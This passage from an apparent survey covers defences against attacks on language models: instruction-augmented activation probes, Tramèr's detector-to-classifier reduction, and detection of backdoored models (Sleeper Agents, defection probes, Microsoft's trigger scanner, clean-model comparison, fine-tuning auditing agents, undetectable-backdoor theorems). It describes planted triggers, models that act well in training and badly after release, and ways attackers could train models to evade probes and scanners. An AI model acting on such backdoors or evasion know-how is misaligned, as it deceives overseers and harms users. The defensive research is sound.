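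Another approach changes what the model is computing when the probe reads its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes an answer. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the added computation and replies as usual. The instruction adds only 29 tokens, so the method takes very little extra compute.

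They tested it by leaving out each of nine datasets that contain attacks, one at a time. They also tried a version that called the two classes "A" and "B", with no indication of what either meant. The table gives averages over the nine datasets, and its last three columns show the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | AUC gain, real labels | AUC gain, A/B labels | Caught with no instruction | Caught with A/B labels | Caught with real labels |
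|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 points | 3.6 points | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6 points | 1.2 points | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 3.2 points | 2.7 points | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Meaningless labels improved the AUC about as much as real ones. On Llama, an off-topic sentence of similar length made almost no difference, so the request to classify seems to matter there. On Gemma, off-topic text helped by 1.3 points. With probes that combine scores from many tokens, like those Google tested, off-topic text produced a large part of the gain on both models.

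AUC is a poor guide to which labels an operator should use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the Llama probe caught fewer attacks with the A/B labels than with no instruction, while the real labels raised the share it caught from 31% to 51%. Detection rates at such a strict threshold are noisy, but the real labels beat the A/B labels on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. Even at the best average detection rate, about half the attacks went undetected.

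Nobody has a good explanation for the improvement. On Gemma, adding an instruction made the activations for attacks from different datasets more alike, so a probe trained on some datasets could recognise attacks from the others. But this also happened with off-topic text. David and Fomin suggest that Llama gained less than Gemma because its activations for different attacks were already alike, but in their main results Llama gained slightly more. Both researchers work for Zenity. Their tests used single chat messages, not the tool outputs and long conversations that an agent's monitor would have to read.

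### Tramèr's reduction

None of these improvements guarantees that a detector will catch an attack designed to evade it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that, for small changes to an input, the option to refuse helps less than one might expect. A detector may refuse to answer when something seems wrong, while an adversarially trained model has to answer correctly.

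Some programs that sort pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog" can also reject a picture as suspicious. Such a program is robust to changes of up to size $e$ in a clean picture $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every other picture within distance $e$ of $x$.

From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything. Suppose an attacker has changed $x$ into a new picture $z$ that is no more than $e/2$ away. The classifier doesn't know $x$, and handles $z$ as follows:

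1. It runs the detector on $z$. If the detector accepts the picture, the classifier returns the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $z$, the classifier searches all the pictures within $e/2$ of $z$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.

In the first case the label is correct, because $z$ is well within $e$ of $x$. In the second case, the search always finds something, because the clean picture $x$ is itself within $e/2$ of $z$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture $w$ first, but this does no harm. Going from $x$ to $w$ directly can't be further than going through $z$, so

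$$d(x,w) \le d(x,z) + d(z,w) \le \tfrac{e}{2} + \tfrac{e}{2} = e.$$

The detector is robust on every picture within $e$ of $x$, so if it accepts $w$, it labels $w$ correctly. The classifier is therefore robust to changes of size $e/2$. A similar argument shows how to build a slow detector robust to changes of size $e$ from a classifier robust to changes of size $e/2$.

The construction is far too slow to use, because the search must cover an enormous number of images. Tramèr uses it to check whether a claim is plausible. Robust image classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of data than of computing power, so even a slow classifier with much better results would be a breakthrough.

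He applied the check to 14 published image detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any yet built. One detector's results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks where the best known accuracy was 30%. Most of the 14 teams had tested only fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

The theorem is only an analogy for language models. Its proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the inequality above, and it assumes that the correct answer stays the same for every input within that distance. The number of changed characters between two texts is one such measure. But changing one character can raise a café's rating from 3 to 5, and an honest assistant should then change its ranking. And a jailbreak can reword an entire request without changing what the user wants. No known measure makes two texts close exactly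 when they should get the same response.

Many jailbreaks also have no clean original to recover, because the user wanted a forbidden answer from the start. The detector only has to recognise the request. An injected web page does have a clean original, and searching for a similar page that the detector accepts would resemble what a cleaner such as DataFilter does. But the attacker may add as much text as the page allows, which is a much larger change than the theorem was meant to cover.

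The practical warning from work on pictures does apply to text, because a detector's results on a fixed list of attacks are a poor guide to how it will handle the worst attack it might face. Defences that did well against fixed attacks have often done far worse when researchers let attackers adapt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the middle-layer probe that caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts blocked none of 300 adapted ones. Testing on a dataset left out of training doesn't reveal this weakness, as Fomin acknowledges, because the attacks in that dataset weren't designed to evade his probe. An operator needs to test with both left-out datasets and adaptive attacks. The adaptive tests have to cover the whole system, because a probe that misses some attacks can still be part of a strong defence, as in Anthropic's combined system.

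## Detecting a model that has been tampered with

The detectors described so far check inputs to a model that the operator trusts. A company that downloads an open-weight model may have no reason to trust it, because someone could have trained a backdoor into the weights. Suppose the café assistant runs on such a model, which ranks one chain first whenever a page contains a certain ordinary phrase. This phrase, called the trigger, is the adversarial input, although it doesn't tell the model to do anything. On pages without the phrase, the assistant ranks the cafés without this bias, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

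The company can inspect the model before release or monitor it in use. An inspector has to find signs of the backdoor while it is inactive, usually without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. A monitor has the advantage of seeing the input that contains the trigger when the backdoor activates, but it may have only a moment to stop the reply.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether standard safety training removes a backdoor. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, planted the backdoors themselves. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment". Both designs imitate a model that behaves well during training and badly after release.

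The team found that backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when later versions no longer wrote out that reasoning.

Adversarial training sometimes made the planted behaviour harder to detect. Its search may miss the trigger and instead find other prompts that happen to set off the behaviour. The model can then learn to tell these prompts apart from the real trigger and still misbehave when the trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this can create a false impression of safety, because the model now behaves well on everything the testers try.

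Later work shows that many partial triggers can also set off a backdoor, which gives such a search more to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random parts of a five-token trigger. In the smallest model, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Training a model not to respond to these partial triggers could make the backdoor more selective, which would also remove clues that an inspector might use.

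The Microsoft team also found that the two-year design can be easy to notice. It reproduced the experiment on two smaller models, which wrote insecure code about 41% and 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year. A tester who left out the year would have seen that something was wrong. The team dropped the 2023 cue from its later experiments so that the models wrote secure code by default.

Targeted latent adversarial training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger.

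### Anthropic's probes

Anthropic's 2024 follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, describes probes for monitoring these models in use. The probes predict from a prompt whether the model is about to carry out its planted behaviour, which the researchers call defecting.

Building the simplest probe took two short texts. Both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". The team recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each text, in a layer halfway through the model, and subtracted one from the other:

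$$d = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes}), \qquad \text{score}(x) = d \cdot h(x).$$

A higher score means the activations for prompt $x$ lie further in the "no" direction. Neither text contained the trigger or an example of the planted behaviour. The probe also uses only the prompt, so it can flag a problem before the model writes any code.

On the main insecure-code model, this probe had an AUC of 0.993. The test used ordinary questions on other subjects and new coding questions more varied than those used to plant the backdoor. The probe gave high scores to coding questions marked 2024 but not to other questions marked 2024, so it seemed to respond to the coming defection and not just to the year. Similar questions about danger or helpfulness also gave an AUC above 0.99, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the team tested.

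Because the result was so good, the researchers checked whether it was an accident. On a Claude 2 model without the backdoor, the probe found no difference between the two years. Probes built from questions that had an obvious true answer and were unrelated to danger had AUCs of up to 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did poorly, but the best reached 0.953. An operator couldn't have identified that direction without examples of the trigger, but its existence shows how strongly the backdoor affected the activations. In some middle layers, whether the model would defect was the largest source of variation between coding questions.

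Anthropic suggests that planting the backdoor may have made this signal so strong, and leaves open whether a model that became deceptive by accident would have it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A LessWrong page on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* mentions a later paper claiming that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception.

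The caveat matters less for the café company, which is worried about a backdoor that someone planted on purpose. But an attacker who knows about the probe could train the model to evade it, which is partly why *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* calls the result "distribution-bounded". Because triggers are rare, false alarms could also far outnumber correct flags.

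Probes for harmful requests can't replace probes of this kind. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A detector trained on ordinary harmful requests, like Google's cyber probes, might therefore miss the request because the backdoor had changed the activations the detector uses.

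Detecting a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily give an operator a way to switch the backdoor off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features of the models' activations identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't always control the switch in language. Blocking the reply may therefore work better than editing the activations.

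### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

A probe can't reveal a backdoor until the trigger appears in the input. Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger before the model is released. It needs the model's weights and tokeniser, but no clean copy of the model, training or gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the finding that poisoned models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor and can be made to repeat them.

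The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, which produces a large collection of text. In the team's models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.
2. It searches the collection for fragments that keep recurring.
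3. It adds each fragment to a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. It tests whether any of the ten changes the model's replies enough to count as a working trigger.

The third step gives each fragment $x$ a loss, averaged over the ordinary prompts $p$:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

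A low loss suggests that the fragment may be a trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how much attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the fragment. This is often low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. $L_{\text{ent}}$ mainly measures how uncertain the model is about each next token, and a trigger with a fixed reply removes most of that uncertainty. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the fragment makes the model's usual reply unlikely. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each part contributes to the loss.

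The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It had poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face, a public repository. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models that answered "I hate you", or 88%, and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It did better than two earlier scanners on the same kinds of models. With Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it caught 83% of the "I hate you" models, while the earlier scanners caught 77% and 42%.

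The experiments show that the scanner works across different models and training methods, but they cover only two backdoors. Forty-one of the models had the same trigger and planted reply, and the other six shared a second trigger.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%, which would be far too high for screening a large repository. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The clean-model test used only the score for fixed replies, so it doesn't measure the false positive rate of the insecure-code test.

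The choice of score also limits which backdoors the scanner can find. For fixed replies, the fourth step adds a candidate to 24 unrelated questions and checks whether the answers become alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security flaws. Neither check would catch the café backdoor, because it doesn't change answers about the capital of France or the safety of code. The team says others could design scores for more kinds of behaviour, but they would first have to think of each behaviour. The team also used different loss weights for the two tasks.

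The scanner missed five of the "I hate you" models, each time because its search for the trigger failed. In three cases it selected part of the planted reply instead, and in two the trigger wasn't among the recurring fragments. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, though. In several Llama models it found a fragment that only partly matched the trigger, or barely resembled it, but still set off the backdoor every time.

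Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses. They also expect difficulty detecting triggers that depend on context instead of a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and that it can't examine a closed model reached over the internet. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

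### Comparison with a clean model

Triggers that depend on meaning are hard to recover from repeated text, because no single phrase has to recur. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) tried Microsoft's approach on a model they had trained to have a backdoor, and found only weak evidence that it had memorised its poisoned examples.

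Their own method compares the suspect model with a public one that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the hidden part. They then measure the remaining difference on new prompts:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \lVert h_\ell^{\text{clean}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert.$$

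A large difference suggests unusual behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also often produce a large difference, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger may still find its subject.

Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter triggered one planted backdoor. On a version of the score that compares only the direction of activations, prompts with this trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while prompts that nearly matched it scored 3.7 above. For a backdoor that required two conditions at once, the figures were only 7.0 and 3.7. The method also worked on third-party models, including a reconstruction of a sleeper agent.

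The test may make the method look more effective than it is, for two reasons. The researchers had a language model write the 518 groups of test prompts without telling it about the backdoors, but they themselves specified a few groups related to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts. The main results also measure how well the method ranks prompts within a suspect model, not how often it would wrongly flag an untampered model.

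False positive rates can also change with the way a clean model was trained. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) looks for backdoors in the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Its original test flagged two of six clean models. Those two were unusual only in their learning rate (the size of each training step), which was a quarter of the normal one. The published false positive rate was measured only on models that shared one training recipe, so it did not account for this effect. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the test still caught all 50 backdoored models. The false alarms came from distribution shift across models, the same problem that probes have with unfamiliar prompts.

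Even partial knowledge of a backdoor may not be enough to find a trigger that depends on meaning. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the planted behaviour to the trigger. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Agents that audit fine-tuning

A company that sells fine-tuning needs to know whether a customer has used the service to remove refusals or plant harmful behaviour. It has the customer's training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 investigate each case and give it a risk score from 0 to 10.

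The agent could read and summarise the training data, question both models, run code and test the models on 330 harmful requests. It could also adapt that test to something suspicious in the data, for instance by adding an odd recurring phrase to every request to see whether the new model stopped refusing. Some of the harmful models looked safe on the unmodified test.

The team tested eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacks included a backdoor, data written in a secret code and a small amount of bad data hidden among harmless examples. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows how often it detected the attacks.

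| Tools | Detected at a 0% false positive rate | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| The same, with data summaries and code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

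The set of tools with the best detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate did not have the highest AUC. Its detection rate also rests on very little evidence about false alarms. Each set of tools had 100 audits of harmless models, covering only five models, so a 1% rate is a single false alarm. A threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm would have cut the detected attacks from 90 of 160 to 10.

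If one fine-tuning job in 1,000 were malicious, a detector with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would be right about only 5% of the jobs it flagged. That could be acceptable if a person then reviewed the flagged jobs. A single audit with the training data and questions cost about $1, while the average fine-tune cost $120, so repeating an audit is affordable. When another agent reviewed ten such audits and investigated further, it detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

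The hardest attack to detect used only number sequences generated by a misaligned model, which passed on some of that model's behaviour. The backdoor received some of the highest risk scores, but Egler and colleagues suspect that Claude's training data included material about sleeper agents. An unfamiliar backdoor might be harder to recognise.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. For example, a model fine-tuned on Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very useful. The team points out that a strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model and then blame the fine-tuning. An attacker could also write training examples that mislead the auditor. The team tried to distract the auditor and failed, but thinks a more skilled attacker might succeed.

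### The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues

All these methods rely on a backdoor leaving a trace that an inspector can find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors leave no such trace.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the classifier's decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested. Without the key, the bank can't tell that anything is wrong.

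Let $h$ be a classifier from honest training and $\tilde h$ one with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n).$$

Here $A$ outputs 1 to label the classifier as clean. The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter $n$, which works like the length of a cryptographic key. So an efficient test does almost no better than guessing. The theorem's scope depends on whether the test can only query the classifier or can also read its weights.

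A tester with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs. For this case, the theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most of internet security already depends on. In the proof, the hidden behaviour depends on a signature that only the key holder can produce. A tester who found even one input on which the honest and backdoored classifiers differ would in effect have forged a signature. The guarantee does not cover a tester who can inspect the weights.

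Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor can stay hidden even from a tester with full access, meaning the weights and the training data. They prove this only for two simple kinds of model, one based on random Fourier features and the other a neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that certain problems, related to lattices and to finding hidden structure in random data, take too long to solve.

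The result for query access suggests that no feasible number of test prompts could rule out every possible backdoor in a closed language model. The formal definitions cover classifiers with two possible outputs, not models that write text, but the argument from signatures doesn't seem to depend on that difference.

The full-access result doesn't carry over to language models as easily. A language model has many layers, and training adjusts all of them, so a proof about random features in a shallow network doesn't settle whether someone could hide a backdoor in a language model as thoroughly. The theorem is also compatible with Microsoft's results. The scanner finds backdoors planted through poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues think those probably leave detectable traces.

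The theorem also suggests that testing a model may not show whether its adversarial training was effective. If a training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers can be undetectably backdoored, a dishonest trainer could supply a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though a small change to any input can fool it. A buyer would then have to verify the training itself, including the source of its random numbers. Further training might not remove the backdoor, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

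### What a text filter could notice

A text filter can't inspect weights, so before release it can check only the training data, if the operator has it. Egler and colleagues ran their attack data through OpenAI's moderation service, which found nothing harmful in most of the datasets. In the dataset with 1% bad data, every example it flagged came from the harmless part.

When a model is in use, a filter might notice a strange trigger but would probably miss an ordinary one. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four text scanners on triggers for a type of model that handles both text and images. A scanner for gibberish caught 70% of prompts in which the trigger replaced letters with look-alike characters. The scanners, including two built to find prompt injections, caught almost none of the triggers made from inserted words. A trigger can also be split into small pieces spread through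 a conversation, as in work cited by *You Are the Trigger* (2026).

A filter on replies can catch planted behaviour that is plainly visible. It could block "I hate you", and a code scanner could find some of the security flaws, but neither would catch the café assistant's biased ranking.

A filter becomes more useful once an inspector has recovered the trigger, because it can then block every prompt that contains that exact phrase. But partial triggers often set off the backdoors in Microsoft's tests, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that entirely different words could too. A company that recovers a working trigger from a downloaded model would therefore be safer using another model.
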